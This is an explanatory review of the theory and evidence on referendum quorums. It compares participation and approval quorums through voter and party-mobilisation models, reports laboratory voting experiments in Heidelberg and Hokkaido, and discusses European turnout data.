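With ten voters and a quorum of three, an equilibrium in which both sides vote exists under both rules when voting costs c = 0.13 and support is fairly even, but only under the participation quorum at c = 0.15. Under a participation quorum, a 2–1 vote is valid and the change passes, so one more no vote would give the opponents a coin toss. At 2–2, one more no vote would win outright. Under an approval quorum, the status quo is safe in both cases because two yes votes aren't enough. The approval quorum protects opponents better, so their ballots matter less often. If the two sides are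 expected to cast equal numbers of votes, an opponent's ballot is worth at most about 0.137 under the approval quorum and just over 0.150 under the participation quorum, so a cost of 0.15 exceeds only the first.

Three yes votes are harder to obtain than three ballots, so an approval quorum is stricter than a participation quorum set at the same number. Some of the apparent effect of quorum type in the ten-voter model may therefore come from this difference in strictness. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a quorum of four ballots with one of three yes votes.

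A coordination equilibrium is impossible if the approval quorum is more than half the number of voters. A no vote can then never change the result, because the status quo stands unless the yes votes meet the quorum, and if they do, the opponents are too few to match them. Opponents therefore have no reason to vote. Under a participation quorum of the same size, both sides may still vote.

Vorobyev and colleagues prove that everyone votes under either rule if voting costs no more than a certain threshold. This threshold does not depend on Q as long as the participation quorum is below N or the approval quorum is at most N/2. When everyone else votes, a ballot matters only if the others are split as evenly as possible. The threshold is half the probability of that split, calculated for the side that is less likely to benefit from it. With ten voters, it is 0.123 if support is even and 0.037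 if only 30% are expected to back the status quo. With 100 evenly divided voters it is about 0.04, and with a million it is about 0.0004. If the outcome of a national referendum were worth €100 to each voter, full turnout would require that voting cost no more than four cents. The model is therefore more useful for boards and small assemblies than for countries.

### How the status quo's expected support matters

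In the earlier calculations, a boycott depended on the size of a faction, f. Here it depends on α, the expected share of voters who support the status quo, but these voters can't act together.

In a coordination equilibrium, turnout is highest when the sides are about equal. At c = 0.13 with ten voters, a quorum of three and α = 0.5, each voter turns out with a probability of about 93%, and the status quo wins half the time. Each side's probability of winning stays at exactly one half whenever neither side votes with certainty, because the turnout rates adjust until the sides are balanced. As α falls, the opponents all vote to keep up, while the supporters vote less often. As α rises, the supporters all vote and the opponents vote less often. At either extreme, the smaller side has no reasonable chance of winning, so its members stop voting and the equilibrium no longer exists. With a stricter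 quorum, this happens at less extreme values of α.

In an abstention equilibrium only supporters of the change vote. Enough of them must vote to meet the quorum, but not so many that each would rather stay home and rely on the others. At c = 0.13 and Q = 3, the expected yes vote is 43% of the electorate for any α up to 0.57, because each supporter is less likely to vote when the change is more popular. When α is above 0.57, all the supporters vote and turnout falls as their number falls, until at about 0.92 the quorum is so unlikely to be met that nobody votes.

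The next table gives the probability that the change passes in the abstention equilibrium, using the formula with c = 0.13 and ten voters. This probability is the same for a participation quorum and an approval quorum. The second column shows the result if everybody voted and there were no quorum.

| Chance that each voter backs the status quo | Everybody votes, no quorum | Quorum of 3 | Quorum of 5 | Quorum of 8 |
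|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 88% | 89% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 62% | 0% |
| 70% | 10% | 62% | 15% | 0% |

A low quorum works against the status quo. Even when 70% of voters are expected to oppose a change, it passes more often than not under a quorum of three, because the opponents stay at home and three yes votes are easy to find. This also happens under an approval quorum, although Maniquet and Morelli's model rules it out. With a quorum of eight, the status quo is safe even when voters are evenly divided, because supporters of the change see no chance of getting eight votes and don't try.

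Vorobyev and colleagues find the same dividing line more generally. If the quorum is at most half the number of voters, the status quo almost always does better when its supporters vote. If a participation quorum is more than half, it does better when they stay at home. With a low quorum, a boycott therefore almost always hurts the opponents of change, but none of them can end it alone. *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* had already concluded that quorums, though meant to protect the status quo, do not necessarily do so and may help minorities impose their will.

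In *Participation quorum when voting is costly*, Matveenko, Valei and Vorobyev (2022) found that a stricter quorum raises turnout when the status quo has little support and lowers it when support is high. The abstention equilibria in the table follow this pattern. At α = 0.3, expected turnout is 43%, 64% and 70% under quorums of three, five and eight. At α = 0.7, it is 30%, 30% and zero.

### What each model implies for the choice of a quorum

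Maniquet and Morelli advise replacing a participation quorum with an approval quorum. Their advice is clearest for participation quorums below 50%, where an approval quorum removes the danger that a change will pass against a silent majority. They also consider it reasonable above 50%, because people will not always agree that participation is the right measure of legitimacy.

Vorobyev and colleagues also prefer approval quorums on balance, but for a different reason and with more conditions. They judge a rule by voter welfare, which is the average voter's chance of getting the preferred result minus the effort of voting. If the quorum is at most half the number of voters and the change is at least as popular as the status quo, an approval quorum does at least as well as a participation quorum, because it is less likely to have a coordination equilibrium, in which both sides make the effort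 to vote but their votes largely cancel out. If the quorum is more than half, the participation quorum usually does better, because it allows an equilibrium in which both sides vote.

In Vorobyev and colleagues' account, the height of the quorum matters more than its type. As the table shows, changing Q makes little difference if the opponents vote but a great deal if they stay at home. No value of Q is best for every α, and those who write the rules seldom know α, since the same quorum will apply to many proposals. The paper therefore looks for the rule that does least harm in the worst case, and recommends an approval quorum of about half the voters or no quorum at all. In the table, the result under a quorum of five is always within 12 percentage points of the full-turnout result, while quorums of three and eight each miss it by about 50 points in at least one row.

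The models' implications for having no quorum are less clear. According to the introduction to the 2023 study, Matveenko and colleagues found that having no quorum is never socially optimal. But in 2022 they wrote that a quorum close to half the number of voters, or none, may be a reasonable choice, and the later part of the 2023 study agrees. The statements are compatible if some quorum does better than none at each known level of support, but having none is still a safe choice when support is unknown. A slightly wrong quorum can be worse than none because it creates equilibria in which one side or everybody stays at home. Without a quorum, there is only one equilibrium.

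When nobody votes in Vorobyev and colleagues' model, the status quo wins, so its supporters get 1 and everyone else gets 0. Average welfare should then be α, the share of voters who prefer the status quo, rather than the 0.5 given in the paper. If α is 90%, an equilibrium in which nobody votes is very nearly ideal, since most people get what they want without anyone having to vote.

The recommended quorum of half the voters also can't be applied directly to a referendum. Everyone in this model has a preference, so half the voters means half of those who care about the question. Many people in a national electorate don't care, so an approval quorum of 50% would block almost everything. If roughly 60% of the electorate cares, half of them is 30% of the whole, which is within the range that laws on approval quorums commonly use. But the share of people who care varies by question, and a fixed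 percentage can't account for that.

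## What changes when parties and campaign groups bring out the vote?

Parties and campaign groups decide how hard to work at getting their supporters to the polls. Those decisions can explain mass abstention in a national referendum better than individual voters' fear that their own votes will complete the quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi build their model around those decisions, and their voters respond to campaigns without calculating the odds of a close result.

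### Two parties and an uncertain electorate

A *reform party* wants the change to pass and a *status quo party* wants it to fail. Each values winning at B and decides how much to spend on bringing out its own supporters, without knowing how much the other will spend. The reform party spends R and the status quo party spends S, in the same units as B. A party that spends x gets a share m(x) of its supporters to vote. This share rises with spending, but by less with each extra unit. Nobody votes unless a party campaigns for their vote, so m(0) = 0.

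Neither party knows how many supporters it has. The share of the electorate that favours the change, r, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The yes vote is then Y = r × m(R) and the no vote is N = (1 − r) × m(S). Without a quorum, the change passes with probability

P = m(R) / (m(R) + m(S)).

The reform party's expected payoff is B × P − R, and the status quo party's is B × (1 − P) − S.

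With a participation quorum q, turnout must also reach q. If the status quo party doesn't campaign, every vote is a yes vote, so the change passes when r × m(R) ≥ q. As long as m(R) is larger than q, this has probability

P = 1 − q/m(R).

### An example with a prize of 4

Herrera and Mattozzi work through the case in which B = 4 and m(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Spending 0.69 then brings out half of a party's supporters, and spending twice as much brings out three-quarters.

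Without a quorum, each party increases its spending until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only one unit. If both spend the same amount, R, this happens when B × m′(R) = 4 × m(R), where m′ is the rate at which spending brings out further supporters. With B = 4, this gives e^(−R) = 1 − e^(−R), so each party spends ln 2, or about 0.69. Half of each side votes, and each party has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 2 − 0.69 = 1.31.

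A low quorum doesn't disturb this equilibrium. Suppose the status quo party stopped campaigning while the reform party still spent 0.69. Turnout would be r/2, which misses the quorum if r is below 2q. The status quo party would win with probability 2q and have an expected payoff of 8q, which exceeds its equilibrium payoff of 1.31 only if the quorum is above 16.34%.

| Quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the change passes |
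|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16.34% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 30.9% | 59.5% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Above 49.1% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 25%, the reform party has no active opponent but must meet the quorum with its own supporters alone. It spends 0.96 and brings out 62% of them, so the change passes if at least 40.5% of the electorate favours it. Turnout falls by nearly two-fifths, yet the change is more likely to pass than without a quorum.

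A higher quorum makes the reform party spend more for a smaller chance of winning. At a quorum of 49.1%, it would have to spend 1.31 for a 33% chance of a prize worth 4, so it would only break even. Above that level it gives up and nobody votes. The limit rises with the prize, and a prize of 4.2 would keep the reform party campaigning under a 50% quorum.

### Why half a campaign is worse than none

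Under the 25% quorum, the status quo party has a 40.5% chance of winning if it stays silent. If it brought out a tenth of its supporters, their no votes would help meet the quorum but fall far short of a majority, and its chance would drop to 29%. Campaigning helps only if the party spends enough to compete for the majority. The best such campaign costs 0.69 and raises its chance to 44.6%. Winning is worth 4 to the party, so the extra four percentage points are worth about 0.16, less than the campaign costs, and the party stays silent.

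The switch from campaigning to silence has a gap, at quorums between about 16.34% and 16.65%, where no pair of fixed spending levels is an equilibrium. At a quorum of 16.5%, for example, the status quo party does slightly better by staying silent if the reform party spends 0.69. But if the status quo party stays silent, the reform party raises its spending to 0.79, because it then has to reach the quorum alone. The status quo party then does slightly better by campaigning, and once it campaigns, the reform party wants to go back to 0.69.

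Herrera and Mattozzi find a *mixed-strategy* equilibrium in this range, meaning that a party chooses at random between actions. The reform party spends between 0.69 and 0.79, an amount at which its opponent does equally well by campaigning or staying silent. The probability that the status quo party campaigns falls from one to zero as the quorum rises through the range. Such a range exists for any size of prize.

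### The quorum paradox

Without a quorum, expected turnout in the example is 50%. With a 40% quorum, it falls to 34.8%. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the *quorum paradox*, in which expected turnout exceeds the quorum only if the quorum is not imposed. In the example, it occurs for every quorum between one-third and one-half.

The paradox concerns expected turnout, so a particular vote can still be valid. Turnout reaches the 40% quorum in 42.6% of cases, namely those where support for the change is high enough.

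The problem is worst at 50%, the most common participation quorum. In this model the status quo party never campaigns under such a quorum. Only supporters of the change turn out, and on average they are half the electorate, so expected turnout stays below 50% however much the reform party spends. With a prize of 20 instead of 4, expected turnout is 83% without a quorum and 46% with one. A 50% quorum therefore lowers expected turnout in any vote that would otherwise have drawn more than half the electorate.

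That result depends partly on the assumption that nobody votes without being prompted. Herrera and Mattozzi show that if committed partisans always vote, as many people do, both parties may campaign even under a quorum above 50%. A small number of such voters doesn't change the general pattern.

### Who gains from the quorum?

When the status quo party is silent, expected turnout is half of m(R), so the chance that the change passes can be written as

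P = 1 − q/(2 × expected turnout).

The probability P that the change passes is above one half exactly when expected turnout is above the quorum. A participation quorum that stops the status quo party from bringing out its voters therefore fails in at least one of its usual aims. Either expected turnout is no higher than the quorum, or the change is more likely to pass than without a quorum. In the example, the switch between these two outcomes occurs at a quorum of one-third, where the change has an even chance of passing and expected turnout is also one-third.

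A lower chance of winning does not necessarily make the status quo party worse off, because it also saves the cost of campaigning. Herrera and Mattozzi state that the party does worse with a quorum of 25% than without one. But their own formula, B × q/m(R), gives it a payoff of 1.62, compared with 1.31 without a quorum. It is worse off only if the quorum is between about 16.3% and 18.5%. The reform party's payoff also rises, to 1.42. Both parties gain because together they spend 0.96 instead of 1.39.

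This saving may harm ordinary opponents of the change. If 41% of the electorate favours the change and 59% opposes it, the change passes under the 25% quorum, with about 25% of the electorate voting for it and almost nobody voting against. A low participation quorum can also let a change pass against a silent majority when voters decide on their own whether to vote, but here the opponents stay at home because their party found a campaign too expensive.

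### A quorum low enough to keep both sides campaigning

Herrera and Mattozzi propose correcting the quorum for its effect on campaigns. If a country wants referendums to draw a turnout of at least t, they would set the quorum so that the status quo party does not campaign only in votes that would have drawn less than t without a quorum.

For the mobilisation function in the example, turnout without a quorum is B/(4 + B). A vote that draws exactly t therefore has a prize of B = 4t/(1 − t), and each party spends R = −ln(1 − t). The status quo party's payoff is B/2 − R if it campaigns. If it stays silent, it wins when r × t is below q, which is worth B × q/t. It keeps campaigning as long as

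q ≤ t × (1/2 − R/B).

Substituting the values of R and B gives the highest quorum that meets this condition:

q = (2t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)) / 4.

For a target of 40%, the corrected quorum is (0.8 − 0.306)/4, or about 12%. For 50% it is 16.3%, the limit found above for a prize of 4, and for 60% it is 21%. The corrected quorum is always less than half the target because the logarithm is negative. If the legal quorum were instead set at 40%, the status quo party would campaign only in votes that would draw a turnout of at least 91% without a quorum.

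The correction removes the paradox, but many defenders of quorums also want them to invalidate votes that few people care about, and the corrected quorum doesn't do this. Although designed to encourage participation, it can make it easier to change the law on a question of little interest. Suppose the prize is only 2, so that turnout would be 33% without a quorum, below the 40% target. With the corrected quorum of 12%, the status quo party stays silent and expected turnout falls to 19%. The reform party easily reaches 12%, and the change passes with a probability of 68% instead of 50%.

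The formula also assumes that both parties value winning equally and that officials know how well campaigns work. Herrera and Mattozzi suggest that a country that wants to favour the status quo might do better to make referendums harder to call.

### Why no supermajority does the same job

A supermajority requirement also protects the status quo, but none is equivalent to a given quorum, because the support needed under a quorum falls as the stakes rise, while a supermajority requirement is the same for every vote. Under a 40% quorum with a silent status quo party, the change passes if at least 0.4/m(R) of the electorate favours it, where m(R) is the share of its supporters that the reform party brings out. With a prize of 4, the reform party brings out 70% of its supporters, and the change needs the support of 57% of the electorate. With a prize of 20, it brings out 90%, and the change needs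 only 44%.

A supermajority requirement would also change the campaign. If a proposal needed 60% of the votes cast and the status quo party stayed silent, the yes side would win with 100%, so the party would have to campaign to have any chance.

### When the status quo party expects a majority

In the calculations so far, each party expects, on average, half the electorate to support it. Herrera and Mattozzi also let one side expect more supporters. If the status quo party expects a majority, the quorum must be higher before it stays silent instead of campaigning, because the same spending brings out more votes when a party has more supporters.

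The example changes only modestly if the likely values of r shift so that the status quo party expects two-thirds of the electorate to support it. In the case that Herrera and Mattozzi consider, an even split remains as likely as before, so without a quorum both parties still spend 0.69, but the status quo now wins three times out of four. The table gives the quorum above which the status quo party no longer runs its usual campaign.

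| Expected support for the status quo | Status quo wins without a quorum | Highest quorum at which both parties spend 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 25% | 13.8% |
| One-half | 50% | 16.3% |
| Two-thirds | 75% | 17.5% |

All three limits are far below the usual legal quorums. With a quorum of 25%, even the party that expects two-thirds support does not campaign, and the status quo's chance of winning falls from 75% to 62%. When turnout is known in advance, a united faction that outnumbers the supporters has no reason to boycott, since it can win by voting. But a party that has to pay to bring out its voters may prefer a somewhat smaller chance of winning without that expense.

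### Do approval quorums work any differently?

In a longer 2006 version of their paper, Herrera and Mattozzi prove that an approval quorum has the same equilibria as a participation quorum of the same size. If the status quo party does not campaign, no opponents vote, so the two thresholds coincide. If it campaigns seriously, winning a majority is harder than reaching the quorum under either rule.

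Participation and approval quorums differ only in how a small campaign by the status quo party affects its chance of winning. With a 25% quorum and the reform party spending 0.96, bringing out a tenth of the opponents cuts that chance from 40.5% to 29% under a participation quorum but leaves it at 40.5% under an approval quorum. The campaign would cost money in both cases, so the party doesn't run it. Under an approval quorum, not campaigning saves the party money but doesn't help prevent the change.

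Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that a participation quorum looks "much fairer but much sneakier" than an approval quorum. They recommend that lawmakers who want to favour the status quo do so openly, with an approval quorum.

However, the equivalence depends on nobody voting unprompted. If a tenth of the opponents always vote, a silent status quo party can avoid the loss from 40.5% to 29% under a participation quorum only by persuading them to stay at home, which it does not need to do under an approval quorum.

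### Parties or voters?

Maniquet and Morelli, who argue that approval quorums are better than participation quorums, accept that the difference becomes "undiscernable" in models that focus on parties' efforts to mobilise voters. They say the same is true of models of *ethical voting*, in which people follow whatever rule of behaviour would be best for their group, because such voters coordinate as if a leader had mobilised them. They intend their conclusion for people who accept that elections should be studied through the choices of individual strategic voters.

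Modelling parties instead of individual voters doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Vorobyev and colleagues modelled individuals and also found little difference between the quorums. In their model and Herrera and Mattozzi's, but not in Maniquet and Morelli's main one, either the voter or the party must spend effort or money to get a no vote cast.

How much the type of quorum matters therefore depends on how many opponents would vote without a campaign. If there are few, either type will mainly affect the parties' budgets.

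Some evidence suggests that voters follow party instructions on whether to vote. *Partisan cues and voters mobilization in a referendum* (Nemcok, Spac and Voda, 2019), a study of Slovakia, found that these instructions influence voters much as advice on which side to support does, and under some rules even more strongly. Unclear instructions had less effect. This supports the assumption that organisers can change turnout, but it doesn't show that voters would stay at home without them.

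In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, the status quo party can hold down turnout only by not campaigning, but real politicians sometimes campaign for abstention. Stockwell and Atikcan (2026), in *On the determinants of referendum boycotts in Europe*, give the example of Hari Kostov, the prime minister of Macedonia, who in 2004 urged voters to boycott a referendum so that it would miss its 50% turnout requirement. Such an appeal can keep home loyal opponents of the proposal, whose unprompted votes would otherwise help meet the quorum.

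A boycott may also fail if the reform party's advertising alarms opponents enough to bring many of them out, because the status quo party then can't keep turnout down by staying silent. Herrera and Mattozzi assume at first that each party's spending affects only its own supporters, then consider effects on opponents. They think such a strong reaction is unrealistic, and their results still hold with a weaker one. If the advertising instead discourages opponents from voting, turnout falls further and the status quo party has more reason to rely on the quorum.

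## What have laboratory experiments found?

Referendum returns don't show which absentees stayed home on purpose, or what they wanted. In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign each person a side, pay them if it wins, and change only the quorum. Three experiments did this with students who had no leaders and could not talk to one another, so the experiments test the models in which each voter decides alone.

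### Nine voters who name a price

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues ran their first experiment, published in 2016, with 144 students at the University of Heidelberg, who took part in 48 votes in groups of nine. In each round a computer randomly assigned each participant to a team for change or a team for the status quo. Everyone knew the chance that any other person was on the side of change (3, 4, 5 or 6 in 9), but not how many people were on each team. Each member of the winning team earned 600 points, worth €30, whether or not they had voted. Participants were paid their average earnings from ten randomly chosen rounds.

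Participants stated the most they would pay to vote before learning the cost. The computer then drew a cost between 0 and 100 points. Participants voted and paid that cost only if it was no higher than their stated price, so they gained nothing by misstating it. Every cost was equally likely, so a stated price of 40 meant a 40% chance of voting.

All groups played some rounds without a quorum. Half also played rounds with a participation quorum of four ballots, and the other half played rounds with an approval quorum of three yes votes. The table gives the average chance of voting in per cent, with opponents first and supporters second.

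| Chance that each voter supports the change | No quorum | At least 4 ballots | At least 3 yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 9 | 63 and 25 | 24 and 44 | 36 and 29 |
| 4 in 9 | 63 and 49 | 27 and 57 | 39 and 46 |
| 5 in 9 | 49 and 63 | 18 and 67 | 36 and 64 |
| 6 in 9 | 25 and 63 | 8 and 70 | 16 and 70 |

Both quorums led more opponents to abstain, and the participation quorum had the stronger effect. Some supporters voted more often, but not enough to make up the difference. Overall turnout was 54% without a quorum, 47% with the approval quorum and 40% with the participation quorum. Average turnout fell below the participation quorum of four ballots out of nine (44%) only when that quorum was in force. The experiment thus produced, without parties, the quorum paradox that Herrera and Mattozzi derived for competing parties.

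The evidence that opponents' turnout fell under the participation quorum is very strong. At each level of support, opponents voted less in all eight groups, so the test on group averages gives the lowest p-value possible with eight groups. The difference between the two quorums is less certain. It is significant at all four levels of support in a regression on individual choices, but at only one in a comparison of group averages.

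### How many opponents refused to vote at any price?

Someone who states a price of zero will not vote if voting costs anything. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues count this as a boycott, so they can measure boycotting directly, which official counts do not allow. They discarded the first 12 rounds as practice, then estimated how often opponents boycotted.

| Expected opponents among the nine | No quorum | At least 3 yes votes | At least 4 ballots |
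|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 41% | 84% |
| 4 | 5% | 23% | 74% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% | 61% |
| 6 | 2% | 25% | 59% |

The participation quorum increased boycotts by more than 40 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, and by 57 to 69 points according to its detailed estimates. The approval quorum increased boycotts by 17 to 23 points, although under that rule opponents gained nothing by staying home except saving the cost of voting.

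Opponents who expected to be few were the most likely to boycott, as the arithmetic of faction size suggests. But most of those who expected to be in the majority also stated a price of zero, which was risky. With five opponents and four supporters, the opponents win if everyone votes, but if they all stay home, the four supporters can meet the quorum and pass the change.

A boycott in these groups could never defeat a majority that turned out in full, because five supporters were enough to exceed the quorum. It could work only because some supporters abstained to avoid the cost of voting.

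### Which predictions held?

As the pivotal-voter model predicts, quorums reduced turnout by keeping opponents at home. The model allows several equilibria under each quorum, and behaviour under the participation quorum was closest to the abstention equilibrium, in which no opponent votes and 87% to 100% of supporters do. But actual turnout was 8% to 27% among opponents and 44% to 70% among supporters. More opponents voted under the approval quorum, though still well below the 68% to 85% predicted for the equilibrium in which both sides vote.

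One reason for the difference may be that people make mistakes. *The mathematics of the pivotal voter model with quorum requirements* models voters who make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would hurt them more. Under the participation quorum, the abstention equilibrium survives at every level of error considered, with at most 1% of opponents voting. Under the approval quorum, it disappears at three of the four levels of support. At the fourth, where two-thirds are expected to want the change, opponents' turnout rises from zero to 33% as errors become more common. A mistaken no vote can pass the change under a participation quorum by helping to meet the quorum, whereas under an approval quorum it wastes only the cost of voting.

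Errors of this kind don't explain the model's clearest failure, which occurred without any quorum. When one side is expected to be twice as large as the other, the model predicts that 88% of the smaller side and 70% of the larger will vote. Among the students, 25% of the smaller side and 63% of the larger voted. Even with the highest level of error in the calculations, the model predicts higher turnout on the smaller side, at 75% compared with 64%. People who expected to lose seem to have given up, although their votes were worth more than they thought.

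This matters for boycotts because a participation quorum lets a discouraged minority win by not voting. The model accounts for that incentive, but it overestimates how many of the minority would vote without a quorum.

### Paying people for the act of voting

In their second experiment, published in 2020, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues added a reward of 25 points for voting, to represent a sense of civic duty. Voting still cost between 0 and 100 points, so about a quarter of the time the reward covered the cost, whatever effect the vote had. The prize for winning was 425 points. The experiment had 216 new participants, again in groups of nine, and also tested a rejection quorum that let four no votes block a change.

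With this reward, the model has only one equilibrium under either the approval or the rejection quorum, but still has up to three under the participation quorum. The table again lists opponents first.

| Chance that each voter supports the change | No quorum | At least 4 ballots | At least 3 yes votes | Blocked by 4 no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 9 | 66 and 31 | 39 and 40 | 58 and 33 | 63 and 27 |
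| 4 in 9 | 67 and 46 | 40 and 57 | 64 and 46 | 68 and 35 |
| 5 in 9 | 46 and 67 | 25 and 69 | 43 and 69 | 61 and 53 |
| 6 in 9 | 31 and 66 | 20 and 76 | 31 and 69 | 43 and 61 |

The approval quorum now made little difference. It reduced opponents' turnout by at most eight points, compared with up to 27 in the first experiment, and it didn't significantly increase boycotts. This fits the expectation that opponents who vote out of duty lead others to vote. The evidence is indirect, because the two experiments also differed in prize size and participants.

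The participation quorum still discouraged opponents from voting. Where two-thirds were expected to support the change, the most opponents would pay to vote averaged 20 points, less than the reward for voting. Some of them must have declined to vote even when the reward exceeded the cost, presumably because they feared completing the quorum. They gave up little by doing so, since setting a maximum price of zero instead of 25 loses about three points a round, or 19 cents. A strong sense of duty to vote might be harder to set aside than this small reward.

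### Which quorum did best?

The answer depends on the purpose of the quorum. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues used observed turnout rates to calculate how often the status quo would win in groups of known composition.

| Opponents and supporters in the group | No quorum | At least 4 ballots | At least 3 yes votes | Blocked by 4 no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 and 4 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
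| 4 and 5 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 and 6 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum made the wrong result more likely in all four rows. It hurt the status quo when most people wanted to keep it and helped it when most people wanted change. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recommend the approval quorum to anyone who wants to require a minimum level of support with little effect on who votes. They recommend the rejection quorum for decisions that should need a broad consensus. That rule protected the status quo most when the group was evenly divided, and it brought more opponents to the polls when they expected to be outnumbered. By design, it protected the status quo at the expense of majorities, and five supporters lost to four opponents slightly more than half the time.

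Averaged over the table's four rows, the side that most people preferred won 77.5% of the time without a quorum, 77.5% with the approval quorum, 76% with the rejection quorum and 71% with the participation quorum. The approval quorum prevented some unwanted changes but blocked as many wanted ones, so it is an improvement only for someone who thinks that wrongly changing the law is worse than wrongly keeping it.

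### Seven quorums among thirteen voters

The Heidelberg experiments used a single level of each quorum. Hizen varied the level and departed from earlier work in what he assumed happens after an invalid vote. Hizen and Shinmyo (2011), in *Imposing a turnout threshold in referendums*, assumed that an invalid vote preserves the status quo, so only opponents have a reason to spoil it. They found that any quorum above a negligible level can induce opponents to do so. Hizen's later model assumes that voting is costless and that an invalid vote is worth the same amount, v, to everyone. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, with v in between, so either side may want to spoil the vote.

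A voter's ballot can complete the quorum so that their own side wins (with probability p), complete it so that the other side wins (q′), or, if the vote is valid anyway, turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a victory. Let t be half the probability of this last case, since either change raises the chance of winning by one half. The voter turns out if

(1 − v)p + t ≥ vq′.

With 13 voters and a quorum between three and 11, this condition allows at least four equilibria: everyone votes, nobody votes, only group A votes, or only group B votes. For some values there are also equilibria in which people vote with a certain probability. If all 13 must vote, full turnout remains an equilibrium only when the sides are nearly equal. For example, if each person has a 60% chance of being in group A, a member of group B who completes the quorum loses the vote two times in three, and would rather the quorum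 not be met.

To find out which equilibrium people would choose, Hizen put 78 students at Hokkaido University in Japan into six groups of 13 for 20 rounds. The chance of being in group A was 51% in three of the groups and 60% in the other three. Participants received 200 yen for a win, 100 yen for an invalid vote and nothing for a defeat. The instructions asked them to choose "0" or "1", without mentioning votes, so that nobody would feel obliged to take part.

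| Ballots required | Rounds | Larger side won | Smaller side won | Tie | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 11 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

When the quorum was five or lower, most members of both groups voted. With larger quorums, members of group A mostly kept voting, while members of group B tended to stay at home. The change was sharpest with 60% odds, where group B's turnout fell from 70–90% to 10–30% when the quorum rose from five to seven. Of the 38 participants in those sessions whose behaviour Hizen could classify, 21 always voted when in group A but voted in group B only under small quorums.

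Participants thus moved from the equilibrium in which everyone votes to the one in which only the expected majority, group A, does. The model also has an equilibrium in which only group B votes, but the announced odds were enough for strangers to coordinate on which side would abstain. With 51% odds, members of group B were less consistent, and many seemed to choose at random. But their turnout didn't match the model's equilibrium in which they randomize. If group A always votes, group B's turnout in that equilibrium rises with the quorum, from 4% at three ballots to 68% at 11, whereas its actual turnout fell.

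### When did the minority gain by staying at home?

Hizen's payoffs can be used to calculate whether group B's members were right to abstain. The table gives one member's expected earnings, in yen, if everyone in group A votes.

| Ballots required | 60% odds, all of B votes | 60% odds, all of B stays at home | 51% odds, all of B votes | 51% odds, all of B stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 67 | 33 | 117 | 59 |
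| 9 | 67 | 77 | 117 | 92 |
| 11 | 67 | 98 | 117 | 100 |

With a quorum of seven, a joint boycott can't help group B. If group A has seven members, it wins whether or not group B votes, and if it has six or fewer, group B is the majority and could have won by voting. With a quorum of nine, a boycott helps if the other side is expected to be clearly larger, but never if the sides are nearly equal. Yet group B's turnout collapsed with a quorum of seven and 60% odds. Once its members expected one another to stay at home, each had little reason to vote, even though they would all have done better if they had all voted.

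The smaller side won three rounds. In each, group B happened to have seven of the 13 members but did not know it was the majority. Only two or four of them voted, so the six in group A won.

The study's published version (2021) adds larger groups. Hizen reports that members of the expected minority abstained more aggressively in these groups, and that the actual minority could win when the two sides were expected to be of similar size. A group that expects to be slightly smaller often turns out to be larger, so abstaining is most likely to forfeit a majority in this case. Hizen recommends either no quorum or one so small that most voters expect turnout to far exceed it. On this view, the small quorum is the better choice for anyone who also worries about very few people making the decision.

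### From a laboratory to a national vote

These results are hard to apply to a referendum mainly because a single ballot matters much more in a small laboratory group. In the first Heidelberg experiment, when two-thirds were expected to want the change, an opponent's vote had about a 22% chance of bringing turnout up to the participation quorum while yes was ahead, based on the observed turnout rates. Voting would have reduced the opponent's expected winnings by about 120 points, more than the highest possible cost of casting the vote. In an electorate of a thousand, the corresponding chance can be one in millions. The rise in boycotts of 57 to 69 percentage points therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be in a national vote.

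Hizen accepts this and concludes that strategic abstention in a real referendum needs strong leadership in the minority or reliable expectations about what others will do. Participants had neither leaders nor polls, but they knew the exact odds of support, which helped them predict others' choices in much the same way. Voters would have no such guide in a campaign that both sides expect to win.

The experiments could also understate the problem for other reasons. Everyone had a stake in the result, so there was no large group of indifferent people whose absence would help a boycott succeed. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also set the prize at several times the cost of voting, so that turnout would be high without a quorum and the quorum would have a fair chance of doing no harm. Where turnout is already low, a boycott can succeed with fewer opponents staying at home.

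Hizen's results also fit some votes better than others. In that experiment, both sides received the same middling payoff if the vote was invalid, as might happen where a town council then decides. In Italy or Slovakia, an invalid vote preserves the status quo, so supporters of a change would have no reason to stay away, even if they expected to be the minority.

The experiments are better evidence on the rules themselves, because the same students voted with and without a quorum. They apply most directly to committees and company boards, where nine or 13 people do decide and often know roughly how the others lean. Members can also talk beforehand. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues propose letting participants communicate before an anonymous vote, which would show whether opponents organise a boycott or agree that they will all turn out.

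## What do real votes show?

Comparing countries with and without a quorum can mislead, because countries choose their own rules and their reasons for choosing them may also affect turnout. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which quorum each group faces.

### Turnout across Europe

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães studied all referendums that European Union countries held between 1970 and 2007. According to a summary of the results by Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues, a participation quorum reduced turnout by up to 14 percentage points and an approval quorum had no effect.

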